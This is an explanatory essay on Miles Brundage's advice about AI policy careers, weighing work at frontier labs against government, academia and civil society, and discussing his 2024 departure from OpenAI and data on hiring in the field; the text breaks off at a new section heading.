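# Miles Brundage on AI policy careers inside and outside frontier labs

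## Brundage's career and the 2017 guide to AI policy work

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who has worked in government, at universities, at OpenAI and in the nonprofit sector. He has published career advice for the field since 2017, and by 2024 he was giving it privately several times a week, according to *FAQs and general advice on AI policy* (Brundage, 2024). His advice is particularly relevant to people choosing between jobs inside and outside AI companies, because he spent six years at OpenAI and then chose to leave.

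In 2024, Brundage defined AI policy as the theory and practice of authoritative decisions about AI by public and private actors. His similar 2017 definition referred to "societal" decisions, a word he preferred to "governmental" because governments are only some of the bodies that decide. Under either definition, an employee who helps a company decide whether to release a new system is doing policy work, as is a civil servant drafting a rule. This is why he treats frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), as places to make policy as well as companies to regulate. Much of his advice looks ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the tasks people can do.

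Brundage studied political science at George Washington University and started out in energy policy in Washington at ARPA-E, a research agency in the US Department of Energy. He moved towards AI because fewer people were working on it and its effects could be very large. He took a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology at Arizona State University, and while finishing it he joined the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In 2018 he went to OpenAI as a research scientist on the policy team. He later became head of policy research and then senior advisor for AGI readiness, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*. His team developed OpenAI's programme in which outside experts probe its systems for flaws, according to *Miles Brundage*, a profile by IFP, a think tank where he is a fellow. He left OpenAI in October 2024 and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that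 promotes independent auditing of AI companies.

### What to work on first

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good through their careers, published Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* in June 2017, when he was at Oxford. Technical research on making AI safe had grown quickly in the preceding few years, and policy had not kept up. Brundage thought the gap was urgent because solutions might take a long time to put in place, some questions are easier to settle before interests become entrenched, and nobody could rule out a sudden advance in AI.

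He divided the work into four kinds:

- Researchers analyse the strategic situation, evaluate proposals and come up with new ones.
- People inside governments and companies gather views, negotiate what their colleagues will accept, and carry measures out.
- Advocates build support for good solutions and awareness of the problems.
- Recruiters connect job seekers with employers and persuade people that the subject matters.

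These kinds of work don't correspond exactly to types of employer. A researcher could work in a ministry, a company, a university or a nonprofit, and Brundage noted that one person could both devise a policy and help implement it.

Brundage ranked research above advocacy for the time being because of "the limited set of good proposals currently available to promote". Robert Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, interviewed him about the guide that same month. In the interview, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017), Brundage compared AI policy to technical safety research a few years earlier, when people had a vocabulary for the problem but no research agenda. When Wiblin asked which policy questions were most important to answer, Brundage picked out the danger that companies or countries would skimp on safety to win a race. As an example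 of a remedy, he suggested giving developers the newest breakthroughs or computing power only if they accepted safety monitoring, though he said twice that he hadn't worked the idea out fully.

Brundage's 2017 ranking was conditional, because he expected advocacy to become critical later if a good solution turned out to need support from many parties. Someone using the guide today should ask whether good proposals are still scarce before adopting its ranking.

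Within research, he steered people towards what he called long-term policy. This covered issues that would arise only, or become much more serious, once AI was far more capable, such as loss of control over a superintelligent system or the geopolitical instability it might cause. Short-term policy covered issues such as liability for driverless cars, algorithmic bias and surveillance. He estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt specifically with highly capable future systems. He expected an extra person to achieve more on long-term policy because the stakes were larger and fewer people worked on it. He still considered short-term work a reasonable way to build skills and credibility, with the advantage that people could be more confident the problems were real.

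The estimate is a guess, and it assumes that the two kinds of work can be told apart. Brundage soon came to doubt this. In a joint interview with his OpenAI colleagues Amanda Askell and Jack Clark, recorded in February 2019 and published by 80,000 Hours as *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, he called the distinction "super overblown" and admitted that he had helped spread it. Both sets of problems plausibly involved the same organisations and even the same steps, such as building links between labs, and AI seemed to be advancing gradually rather than in a sudden jump after a long quiet period. If that's right, much of the other 90% may also have been useful for the long term.

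### How to prepare

Because AI policy drew on many disciplines and had no textbook, Brundage advised newcomers to learn a little about many fields and one field in depth. He suggested that undergraduates double major, pairing computer science with political science, public policy or economics.

As a rule of thumb for building technical knowledge, Brundage suggested reading about three AI papers a week. The aim was "interactional expertise", the ability to hold a casual conversation with AI researchers at a conference and pass for one of them, without being able to write a new research paper. When Wiblin pressed him on the minimum, he said that someone good at digesting a literature could do useful work on, say, AI in authoritarian states with no technical background. He also thought there was plenty for technically strong people to do, for instance on the game theory of arms races. The guide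 describes the move from AI research into policy as particularly exciting because so few people had made it.

Brundage told readers to get some experience in or around a government or a company, because much of what a policy worker needs to know (who the key people are, which levers work, which issues are not up for discussion) is known to people doing the job but isn't in books. That experience could come from the White House, a local authority, an advocacy group that deals with government, or a company's legal division. A strategy job at a large technology firm counted even if it had nothing to do with AI at first.

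An appendix includes a test for people unsure of their fit. Nick Beckstead, then a funder of AI research at Open Philanthropy, suggested that a self-directed person spend 50 to 500 hours on one of the open questions and see whether they made progress. He also thought skill at office politics would matter a lot for people implementing policy and less for researchers.

### Labs and governments as places to work

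In 2017, Brundage argued for each sector mostly on the basis of what a person would learn there, and he did not name a best one. He told Wiblin that people doing policy at a lab did much the same work as he and his colleagues did at a university, but saw AI development up close, including the problems that existing systems were already causing. That experience taught them what was technically practical. A job with a legislature or a political party taught what was politically practical, and a legislative job also offered some direct influence over what the legislature did.

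Wiblin worried that a person could climb for years in politics and end up on a committee with no say over AI. Brundage advised being opportunistic and moving from committees that are losing relevance to ones that are gaining it, since no single job locks anyone in and the contacts carry over. He also rejected the idea that people outside the labs are irrelevant, because governments could frame the discussion even when they weren't building anything. His example was a 2016 White House report on AI, which drew on four workshops with experts in law, economics, technology and safety.

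The guide was vaguer about where in government to go. Brundage would have picked the White House science office, but the new Trump administration had not yet nominated anyone to lead it. He treated jobs in local government and small firms mainly as training, except in places like California, whose rules others might copy. For people who wanted to implement policy, he said that, other things equal, a higher rank in a government or a major AI company gave them a better chance of making a decision at an important moment.

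Brundage's most concrete recommendation in the interview was a policy research post at the AI lab DeepMind, which he named when Wiblin asked if there was a vacancy he wished someone would fill. He thought the case for it was "pretty clear" for anyone who wanted to influence the conversation and see the latest developments.

In making this case, Brundage did not discuss, in either the guide or the interview, what a lab might stop its staff from publishing or whether outsiders would trust a researcher on a company's payroll. Both issues later figured in his decision to leave OpenAI. As evidence that the labs were a good influence, he cited the early and prominent work on AI safety that their researchers had published. That work is relevant, but it is weak evidence of how a company behaves when safety conflicts with its commercial interests. Brundage was also already fond of OpenAI. In *Why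 I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he recalls staying up all night to write down his thoughts after the company's announcement in December 2015.

The current online version of the guide is more selective about labs than the interview. It recommends only roles in safety, ethics, policy and security at DeepMind, and only the policy, safety and security teams at OpenAI. This restriction may be a later addition rather than Brundage's own advice, because 80,000 Hours has edited the page since 2017 (the reading list includes a post from 2022).

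By the 2019 interview, Brundage was an OpenAI employee. When Wiblin invited the three guests to pitch the company to listeners, Brundage said, according to the 80,000 Hours transcript, that it was big enough to matter technically and credible enough that people noticed and debated what it did, yet "not so large as to be un-steerable". He said a person there could shift the norms of the whole AI community. He also liked the early access. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating system, on the day of the recording, and Brundage had been trying it out for months and had produced some of the samples in the announcement.

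The argument is decent, but it was a recruiting pitch and describes one company at one moment. In the same conversation, Clark spoke of getting "a hundred or 120 people" at OpenAI to agree on constraints. People at a lab still get early access as it grows, but the lab might become harder to steer, so anyone applying the argument to a lab now has to check again whether it can be steered.

Brundage was more guarded about government than he had been in 2017. Responding to an article by Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours that urged people towards US AI policy careers, he agreed that the expected value could be very high but said such a career could also be "a disaster and a huge waste of time". He saw a pretty good chance of no impact and some chance of a huge one, so he advised people to think hard about timing and about what they are comparatively good at. He didn't say which of the two he would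 choose for someone with both offers, but his comments suggest that government was the bigger gamble and depended more on being there at the right time.

### Whether unskilled entrants do harm

Brundage took seriously the risk that people who followed his guide into AI policy could make things worse, and he gave two examples. Someone might promote the idea that advanced AI confers a strategic advantage over rivals without saying enough about cooperation, which would make an arms race more likely. Someone might also discredit the field with sensational or low-quality analysis. He recommended caution and detailed discussion with experts before acting.

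Wiblin raised a broader version of the concern, that clumsy regulation could do damage, publicity could feed a race, and people without technical knowledge could discredit the subject. He asked whether people should hold back until they understood the subject well. Brundage called the concern reasonable but thought it could be overdone. He said there would be "Terminator pictures" and dismissive critics whatever anyone did, and that staying out also has a downside when a person has something to contribute. He recommended that newcomers take a middle course by talking to people in the field, checking their views against surveys of experts, building confidence gradually, and staying modest where they know little.

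This answer works fairly well for reputation, since one more alarmist article does little harm in a debate already full of them. It works less well for regulation and arms races, where a single badly advised official in the right post could do real damage regardless of how much alarmism already exists. For those cases, the guide's advice to consult experts first is the better answer. That advice matters most for people going into government or a lab, because they are the ones in a position to act on mistaken views.

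### How the guide aged

80,000 Hours now heads the guide with a notice that it is likely to be outdated and directs readers to a newer one. In April 2024, Brundage called his old career advice "basically obsolete" because the field changes so fast. OpenAI did not exist when he was starting out. At the time of his comment, Anthropic was only a few years old, many nonprofits and startups were only months old, and governments had until very recently had far fewer jobs specific to AI policy.

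The 2017 guide's lists of employers are now out of date, and the 10% estimate probably is too. The advice on how to prepare holds up better, since the reasons for reading technical papers and getting close to real decisions never depended on which organisations existed. Brundage had half expected the lists to become outdated. He told Wiblin in 2017 that many of the places he was recommending hadn't existed five years before, and that people should be opportunistic about where to work.

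## The 2024 advice on choosing a sector and building a career

In April 2024, while managing a team at OpenAI, Brundage wrote up his answers to the career questions people asked him most often. He presented them as personal opinions and warned that his experience in industry, academia and government had probably biased him. He wrote mainly with research in mind, so the document will be less useful to someone who wants to draft regulations or run campaigns.

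Brundage split AI policy into three modes of work (research, implementation and engagement). In his examples, an academic who studies how to design international institutions for governing AI does only research, and someone who leads a company's dealings with one set of outside groups does only engagement. Implementation means putting decisions into practice. His example was the trust and safety team at an AI company, which does a lot of implementation along with some research and engagement.

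As a manager, Brundage spent a disproportionate share of his time in meetings. He also wrote internal memos, commented on drafts and followed other teams' work on Slack. Before becoming a manager, he worked on particular topics in depth and led projects from start to finish, usually over several months.

### How the sectors compare

People usually asked Brundage about industry and academia, but he thought they should also ask about government and civil society (nonprofits, think tanks and advocacy groups). He paired industry with government because both put a person close to new developments and decision-makers, and academia with civil society because both leave a person freer to criticise.

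| Sector | What a person gains | What a person gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Early sight of new systems and a part in the company's decisions | Choice of topic, freedom to publish, a neutral standing |
| Government | A part in laws and orders, and knowledge of what is politically feasible | Choice of topic, freedom to publish |
| Academia | Deep study of an issue, freedom to publish, teaching | Money, computing power, inside information |
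| Civil society | A credible voice in public debate and a role in holding companies and governments to account | Money, computing power, inside information |

Working inside a company or ministry has drawbacks because these organisations mostly want researchers to help with their own decisions, and may or may not care about adding to public knowledge. Their staff therefore work on the next model or bill and have less time for systems that somebody else is building. Publishing is also harder, because readers may take an employee's paper for the organisation's official position. Research that doesn't depend on a particular model or bill could in theory happen anywhere, but Brundage observed that some of it happens only at certain labs, because people there notice the problems sooner and have proprietary information about them.

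Outsiders are more likely to be heard as impartial commentators. Brundage wrote that someone in industry can come across as "maybe informed, but not neutral". He also thought the public often sees civil society's attempts to shape the debate as more legitimate than a company's. But outsiders lack resources and information. Companies know more than they do about the technology, and governments know more about which policies are feasible and likely.

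Pairing industry with government works well for access and autonomy but poorly for money. In its November 2025 guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, 80,000 Hours describes entry-level pay in Congress as notoriously low. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised a 2026 research job at GovAI, a nonprofit research centre, at $134,500 to $170,000. A researcher who left that job for a junior post in Congress would probably gain access but earn less. Civil servants also don't depend on a lab for their salary, so they can be independent of the companies in a way that lab employees can't. It therefore seems better to treat government separately.

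Brundage's comparison also leaves out whether joining a lab does harm. 80,000 Hours treats this as the main argument against such jobs in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which it substantially updated in August 2024. It argues that most roles at these companies speed up the development of dangerous systems, leaving less time to prepare. It makes a partial exception for jobs aimed directly at reducing risk, including some policy jobs, and its overall verdict is "it's complicated". The objection is weaker for a policy researcher than for an engineer who trains larger models, but it still partly applies, since a policy team that wins over regulators also helps the company grow.

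### A worked choice between a lab and a think tank

Ines, a hypothetical lawyer, has spent four years at a telecoms regulator. She wants AI companies to report serious safety incidents, and she has job offers from a lab's policy team and a think tank.

If Ines mainly wants one lab to handle its incidents well, the lab job is the better choice. She could see real incidents, find out who decides what to disclose, and hand over a draft procedure before the company settles on one. At the think tank, she might write a better paper but deliver it a month after the decision. But at the lab she would have to work on whatever it needed next, and she might never be able to publish what she had learned.

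If she wants a law that binds every lab, the think tank looks better, because legislators would have reason to discount her testimony if one of the affected companies paid her salary. A lab employer might also object if she argued for a rule it opposed. At the think tank, she would know less about what happens inside labs, and someone who has never seen an incident report could easily write a definition of "incident" that misses the important ones. She could learn more by interviewing lab staff and testing AI systems herself. Brundage similarly wrote that people in academia and civil society can be more or less close to industry.

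If Ines has no firm goal yet, she might try both, but the order matters. 80,000 Hours warns that employers who prize independence, such as governments and third-party evaluators, may worry about a candidate's history at a lab, especially if the candidate still owns a stake in it. She might also come to share her colleagues' views of the risks, and pay that rewards long service might keep her at the lab after she had decided to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Ines should ask about shares and exit terms before she accepts a lab job, which Brundage's comparison doesn't suggest.

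### Building a career across sectors

Brundage encouraged most people to get experience in more than one sector. He made exceptions for people whose aims tie them to one sector, such as academia for a researcher who cares above all about publishing freely, or civil society for someone who wants to work through activism. He also advised people to use their current position to do what they couldn't do elsewhere. He said students should explore disciplines far from their own, which is hard alongside a full-time job, and people working in or with a company should talk to its technical and product staff.

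Brundage advised against planning for one dream job, because that exact role is unlikely to be open when a person needs work, and someone fixed on it may miss a better opportunity. He suggested applying readily and not taking the listed requirements too literally, since other applicants won't. He also warned people coming from universities that policy work often brings no public credit, because many documents name no authors or name an official who did not write them from scratch. He recommended keeping a record of one's contributions and talking about them when applying for jobs.

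Brundage found many AI policy papers unhelpful because of their timing. Some came too early and were too abstract for anyone to act on, while others were specific but came after the decision. He wrote that a paper published in February may be less useful than the same paper published in January. He valued access partly because it makes it easier to see a decision coming. People without it can partly compensate by spending more time than others learning what current systems can do.

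The example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, suggests that research can start before policymakers are interested, as long as it is concrete. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, CSET staff were studying export controls on AI in 2019, when most policymakers weren't thinking about AI. A few years later the government needed expertise, and CSET researchers testified to Congress about hardware controls. CSET's founding director went on to advise the president on technology and national security. This is only one success story, and 80,000 Hours also reports warnings from several experts that much AI governance research may prove useless. Still, CSET's researchers had studied a specific tool that a government could use, and they were available to explain it when officials became interested.

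Writing in several formats makes good timing easier. Brundage advised people not to put all their effort into formal papers, because tweets and blog posts need less lead time and bring feedback faster. A book review or a comment on a recent paper is enough, with no big new idea required. He stressed writing because he saw it as a kind of currency in AI policy careers. His own team included people trained in law, economics, philosophy and computer science, and he did not treat any single degree as proof that a candidate would add value.

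He also advised people to have a niche, a topic they were the first or the best to tackle, and to read far outside it. People who read the same things as everyone else tend to say the same things, and he thought the most influential ideas often came from connecting distant fields.

Brundage disliked the label "non-technical" because he thought it was vague, people often applied it in biased ways, and it implied that a person's skills were fixed. He instead listed separate skills: mathematics, coding, fluency in the jargon, a feel for what the best systems can do, knowledge of who is working on what, and familiarity with machine learning research and practice. Someone starting from zero in any of these gains a lot from learning the basics and less from each further step.

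He ranked a feel for current systems highest and said it comes from experimenting with them a lot. His emphasis had moved from reading papers in 2017 to using the systems. At the low end of coding skill, he wanted people to be comfortable installing software from a command line or using an API (a way for one program to call another), though he noted that AI was quickly changing which skills any task required. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that people with no technical background were now building complex software with AI tools, which supports Brundage's caveat. Basic coding is probably less of a barrier than in 2024, so the advice to experiment is easier to follow.

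### Whether senior people are scarce

Brundage's impression in 2024 was that AI policy had too few senior researchers, who can run useful projects on their own and mentor others, and too many junior applicants for the jobs available, who need a fair amount of supervision. He called this claim anecdotal and guessed that nobody had examined the data carefully. He still thought the world needed a bigger AI policy field.

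Brundage attributed the shortage of senior people to the field being young, since experience takes time, and to new think tanks and startups competing for the few who had it. Government hiring might create junior openings but wouldn't relieve the senior shortage, because some of the people suited to senior government posts were busy supervising others elsewhere.

Later interviews support him on senior staff. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a training programme for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of people able to supervise others, which forced organisations to hire only those who needed little supervision. Most of the interviews concerned technical safety rather than governance. For governance jobs, the main gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government, which many technically strong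 candidates lacked.

In early 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reported that most AI roles on its job board were for people with one to nine years of experience, with fewer for senior people or complete beginners. This seems to contradict Brundage, who thought a lot of listings were fairly senior. But the board may understate demand for senior people, since employers often told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire very experienced people and may not advertise those jobs publicly.

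*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), a count of 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026, gives a starker picture. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had senior titles such as director or chief of staff. Part of the difference comes from definitions. Among the 11 advertisements that stated a minimum amount of experience, the median was four years, which 80,000 Hours would class as junior. Both counts show few roles for people with no experience.

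Competition for training places is also fierce. Pivotal, which runs a fellowship for people who want research or policy careers in AI safety, typically accepts about 3% of applicants. GovAI took a record 74 people through its three-month fellowship in 2025, while its own research team grew from 11 to 17. GovAI's figures give a rough sense of the competition for jobs after the fellowship, but they overstate it because alumni also went to places such as Google DeepMind and the US Senate.

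Yet *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the hiring evidence from spring 2026, reports that at least a few of the roughly 15 to 20 AI governance fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for. It suggests that these programmes may have struggled to find applicants who met the basic requirements. If so, there is a surplus of applications more than of people ready for the work. The same person may also apply to many programmes, which lowers acceptance rates without adding anyone to the field.

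Brundage was probably right about senior people, and his limited claim about junior people was probably right too. The evidence specific to policy is still thin. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found "close to zero" public information on what policy organisations need and relied heavily on MATS for much of the rest, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

Brundage's explanation for the shortage seems incomplete. If youth were the only cause, the shortage should ease as people gain experience. MATS's interviews suggest that it can sustain itself, because organisations without enough supervisors can't train the juniors who would become supervisors. Interviewees also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI took over more of it. Something similar could happen to junior policy work, such as summarising research. Brundage's practical advice still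 suits this market. He told people to take related jobs, including engineering or product management, publish on AI policy alongside them, and gain experience managing and mentoring others.

### Where current guides send people

Most of the policy jobs that 80,000 Hours advertises are outside the labs. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, which has the same author as the spring 2026 review, analyzes the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. Roles tagged as needing policy skills made up 212 of 386 postings at public institutions, 131 of 440 at nonprofits, 51 of 229 at universities and 90 of 645 at AI labs. The board lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours considers promising, and more than half of the public-sector postings came from the UK AI Security Institute. Even so, someone who will only take a policy job at a lab is competing for a small part of the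 market.

80,000 Hours now puts government first for people who want to influence US policy, whereas Brundage ranked no sector above the others and matched each to a person's goals. *The US AI policy landscape* instead starts from which institutions have power, and picks out the White House, federal departments, Congress and large states such as California. It also includes think tanks, but calls their influence "lumpy", meaning occasionally very high and hard to predict. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* adds that carrying out policies is often a bigger bottleneck than thinking of them. This point fits poorly with the research focus of Brundage's advice, but better with his 2017 view, which put research first only while good proposals were scarce.

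A ranking of offices by power is useful only to people who can get jobs in them. Most federal jobs require US citizenship, many depend on which party is in office, and some need a security clearance that can take many months. 80,000 Hours also advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because promotion is slow. People with government or policy experience have faster routes. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertises an AI Rapid Response Fellowship that places them in executive branch offices as soon as possible. Someone without citizenship or experience would do better to start from Brundage's comparison than from a list of powerful offices.

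The November 2025 guide mostly agrees with Brundage on how to build a career. It too recommends building broad skills and contacts rather than pursuing a narrow career goal, and it goes further by recommending early jobs that have nothing to do with AI. For example, an intern in Congress may spend much of the day answering phones but will learn how policymaking works.

Brundage and 80,000 Hours disagree most clearly about doctorates. Brundage encouraged anyone fairly interested in a PhD to apply, since they could drop out and still be better off. In *The US AI policy landscape*, 80,000 Hours says a PhD is generally not worth it for a policy career because it can take six years or more, with exceptions for research-heavy jobs outside US policy and some executive branch posts. Brundage was writing mainly for researchers, which explains some of the difference, but he considers the benefits of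 starting a doctorate without considering the work a person could have done in the meantime.

That drawback is greater for anyone who expects the main decisions about AI soon. If people expect those decisions within three to five years, 80,000 Hours suggests they move into AI-related work earlier and consider congressional staff jobs, which often require only a bachelor's degree and can lead to an influential role in two or three years. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, however, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued that not everyone needs to plan for the shortest timeline, because a new graduate has far less influence today than a senior official does.

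## The 2024 departure from OpenAI and the case for working outside

On 23 October 2024, six months after writing up his career advice, Brundage announced that he would leave OpenAI that Friday. He described his job advising OpenAI's executives and board as essentially his dream job. He planned to start or join a nonprofit and do research and advocacy on AI policy. In an essay published with the announcement, he explained why he thought he could now achieve more outside the industry.

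### The reasons Brundage gave

The first reason Brundage gave for leaving was that he had no time for several research topics he thought important, and he believed some of that work would have more effect if it came from outside a company. He also found it hard to publish on everything he cared about, because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its output from so many angles. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy for reviewing what staff publish, though he hadn't always agreed with the company's stance. But he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much".

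His views on China suggest why this mattered. Brundage thought that a race between democracies and autocracies would encourage developers to cut corners on safety and would increase the risk of an attack on Taiwan, which is central to the supply of AI chips. According to *End of an Era*, an article about his departure in the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was among those pushing for such a race. An employee who published Brundage's argument would have been contradicting Altman. Still, OpenAI had not silenced Brundage. He had already published on all his main research interests, partly while at the company, and he expected leaving to change his angle and how quickly he could share findings.

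Brundage also wanted to be less biased and to be seen that way. He found it hard to be impartial about an organisation while working with its people every day, and he was sure his analysis had contained some bias. He thought the public was right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. When researchers leave a company, their reputations change faster than their loyalties, but Brundage expected some people to still think he was too sympathetic to industry.

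Finally, he felt he had done much of what he had set out to do. He had already told the executives and board a fair amount about what OpenAI needed to do to prepare for more capable AI. The rest of the world also had to prepare, partly by regulating OpenAI and its competitors, and he thought he could help more with that from outside.

Brundage said that each reason had played some part and that it was hard to tell which was most important. For someone else weighing a lab job, the points about publishing and bias are the most useful, because they apply to almost any policy researcher at a lab. His point about having already given his advice came from six years at OpenAI and would not apply to a new recruit.

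The essay also updates his 2017 view that research should come before advocacy while good proposals were scarce. By 2024 he thought many proposals were still bad or vague, especially on international competition, but some were good enough to act on. His examples were more money for the US AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees exports of advanced chips. In such cases he thought awareness or political will might be all that was missing, so he didn't want to limit himself to research.

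### How the press reported the departure

Journalists treated the departure as another in a series of safety-related exits from OpenAI. In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Fortune journalist David Meyer (2024) linked it to the exits of Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder, and Jan Leike, who had said that safety was taking a back seat to products. Meyer acknowledged that Brundage had not overtly criticized the company, but two of his paraphrases are stronger than what Brundage wrote. Meyer wrote that OpenAI had put increasingly restrictive limits on what Brundage could publish. Brundage had written that the limits had become too much for him, which could mean that the rules had tightened or that he had more he wanted to say. Meyer also reported that Brundage recommended working at OpenAI as long as people took their effect on its culture seriously. Brundage gave that as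 advice to everyone who worked there, not as a condition of joining.

Both articles suggested motives that Brundage hadn't mentioned. Meyer pointed out that his role had narrowed as OpenAI hired senior policy staff from politics and government, and suggested that losing his economics team to the company's new chief economist might have finally led him to leave. Obsolete pointed to reports that OpenAI was trying to restructure as a for-profit company. Brundage had said in 2019 that the company's nonprofit status was part of what attracted him, although he came to accept its for-profit arm after looking into the safeguards. Either explanation could be true, but the evidence for both is circumstantial, and the reasons he gave are enough to explain the decision.

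The newsletter also quoted a Twitter user who doubted that Brundage could have run out of things to tell OpenAI's executives, and concluded that they weren't listening. The doubt has some merit, since each new system raises new questions for an adviser. But Brundage claimed only to have told them a fair amount, and even when executives are listening, an adviser can leave because work elsewhere would add more than further advice.

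Brundage had reasons to be tactful. He thanked Altman, among others, for input on drafts of the essay, and OpenAI had offered to support his next project. Obsolete suggested another possible reason for restraint. A departing employee who criticises a lab pressures it to change and may make regulation more likely, but also discourages other safety-minded people from joining, which could do real harm if the lab's leaders can still be persuaded. The essay is therefore good evidence of the reasons Brundage was willing to defend in public, but much weaker evidence that those were his only reasons.

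### Not ready, but perhaps on track

The essay's most widely repeated line was that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world at large wasn't ready either. Brundage added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this statement controversial. He used "AGI readiness" as shorthand for being ready to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially.

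Brundage wrote that the labs and the world weren't ready, but he declined to say they were on course to be unready when it counted. Whether they were on track depended, he wrote, on how safety and security culture developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, how AI capabilities progressed, and how difficult safety turned out to be. He saw recent additions to OpenAI's board as a step in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career.

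The distinction makes the statement less alarming than it sounds in a headline, but also harder to test. Brundage didn't list what a ready lab would have in place or say when it would need it. He also disliked the term AGI because it suggests a single threshold, and his team had been working on a framework of levels instead. On that view, a lab could be ready for one level of capability but not the next, and it would have to keep preparing as its systems improved.

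### Why Brundage changed his mind about forecasting

A few years earlier, Brundage had told effective altruists that forecasting when AI would reach particular capabilities wasn't necessarily the best use of their time. Many of the policies he favoured made sense whether advanced AI was five years away or twenty, so a more exact date wouldn't change what governments should do.

By October 2024 Brundage had changed his mind and concluded that most policymakers wouldn't act unless they saw the situation as urgent, though he still thought many of the right policies didn't depend on the exact timeline. If the situation was urgent, somebody had to explain why in a way policymakers would believe. He compared this to the warnings about pandemic preparedness that were ignored before COVID. He wanted to combine measurements of what AI systems could do, projections of those measurements, and analysis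 of what particular policies would achieve.

Another reason for Brundage to leave was that people often dismiss a company's claims about rapid progress as hype. A lab employee who warns that powerful AI is close is also advertising the employer's product, a problem that an outsider with no stake in the company doesn't have.

Brundage admitted that by leaving he would lose some information about the newest systems. He thought public information was still enough to justify a sense of urgency, because there wasn't a large gap between what the labs had and what anyone could use. That may not hold if labs keep their best systems private for long periods. His own essay contains an example of outsiders falling behind. People inside the labs had realised that giving a system more computing power while it answers a question, and not only during training, could improve its performance, but public analysis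 of what this meant for policy had only recently begun in earnest.

He also acknowledged that policymakers might respond slowly even if forecasting became very rigorous, and he planned to study why governments had treated some past threats as urgent and not others. The argument for forecasting therefore depends on the assumption that credible evidence prompts officials to act, which Brundage had hypothesized but not yet shown.

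### Whether other people should work at OpenAI

Brundage called working at OpenAI one of the most impactful things most people could hope to do, and thought that in many or most cases people should work there. He argued that regulation settled few of the important decisions about frontier AI, so people at the companies made them, and company culture influenced their choices. Every employee contributed to that culture, and habits formed early might be hard to change once the systems became much more powerful. He singled out jobs in safety, security and spreading the benefits of AI, but he also supported capabilities research and product work by people who would use their influence to make the technology safer.

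He made a similar case in his farewell message to staff, which Obsolete reproduced. Some colleagues had told him they were sad to lose someone willing to raise concerns. He replied that people almost always overestimate the consequences of speaking up, and that they had an obligation to do it even when it was hard. Brundage was well placed to know how OpenAI's managers responded to criticism, but he had been there for six years and advised the board, and a new employee might reasonably expect more serious consequences.

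The argument from culture shows that a job at OpenAI can have a large effect, but not that the effect is good. Brundage didn't answer the objection, which 80,000 Hours takes seriously, that most roles at frontier labs speed up dangerous technology. By the time he left, OpenAI had about 1,700 employees, nearly 1,000 of whom it had added in the previous year, according to Obsolete. One careful person also has less influence on the culture of a company that large, unless the person is senior or works on something critical. The argument should also weaken as laws settle more of the decisions that companies now make for themselves.

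Others were less comfortable recommending OpenAI. One critic urged 80,000 Hours to take OpenAI off its job board because of the company's safety record and treatment of employees. The head of the job board agreed that the company had been significantly manipulative, but the board continued to list some OpenAI jobs.

Brundage made a partial exception for his own field. He thought some policy research was better done outside, and that this was probably less often true of safety and security work. He didn't explain why, but his reasons for leaving suggest an answer. A policy researcher usually needs to publish and to be believed, while someone securing a lab's systems against theft needs to be able to change those systems, and it matters little whether the public sees that person as neutral. Brundage added that OpenAI still needed some people inside to push for good policy positions, and that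 independent safety and security research was valuable too.

### The end of the AGI Readiness team

OpenAI broke up Brundage's team when he left. The economic researchers, who until recently had been part of it, moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The remaining members joined other teams, and Brundage worked with his colleague Josh Achiam to hand some projects to a new Mission Alignment team. It was the second such change in a few months. In May 2024 OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI more capable than people, after both of its leaders left.

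The transfer of projects suggests that OpenAI meant some of the team's work to continue. But Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, resigned in late 2024 because she could no longer see a place there for her own work. Campbell had joined in 2021 to help set up safety policies for OpenAI's API and later moved to policy research. She worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents, and whether AI systems might be sentient. In her farewell message, she wrote that she was glad OpenAI had supported such "neglected, slightly weird" policy research. She said that some of the changes over the previous year had unsettled her and that, after Brundage's departure and the end of the team, she believed she could pursue the company's mission better outside.

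Campbell's account is the best evidence of what remained possible at OpenAI, because she stayed after the reorganisation and did the same kind of work as Brundage. It suggests that research with an obvious use to the company, such as economics, was easier to place elsewhere in the company than research on questions that most people weren't yet asking. One team is limited evidence for that conclusion, and other colleagues who stayed may have had a different experience.

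Her resignation also complicates Brundage's case for leaving. He compared what he could do inside OpenAI with what he could do outside, but a senior person also protects the work of others. OpenAI might have dissolved the team even if he had stayed, but a manager thinking of leaving a lab should still weigh the possible loss of the team's work.

### Whether safety-minded staff should quit

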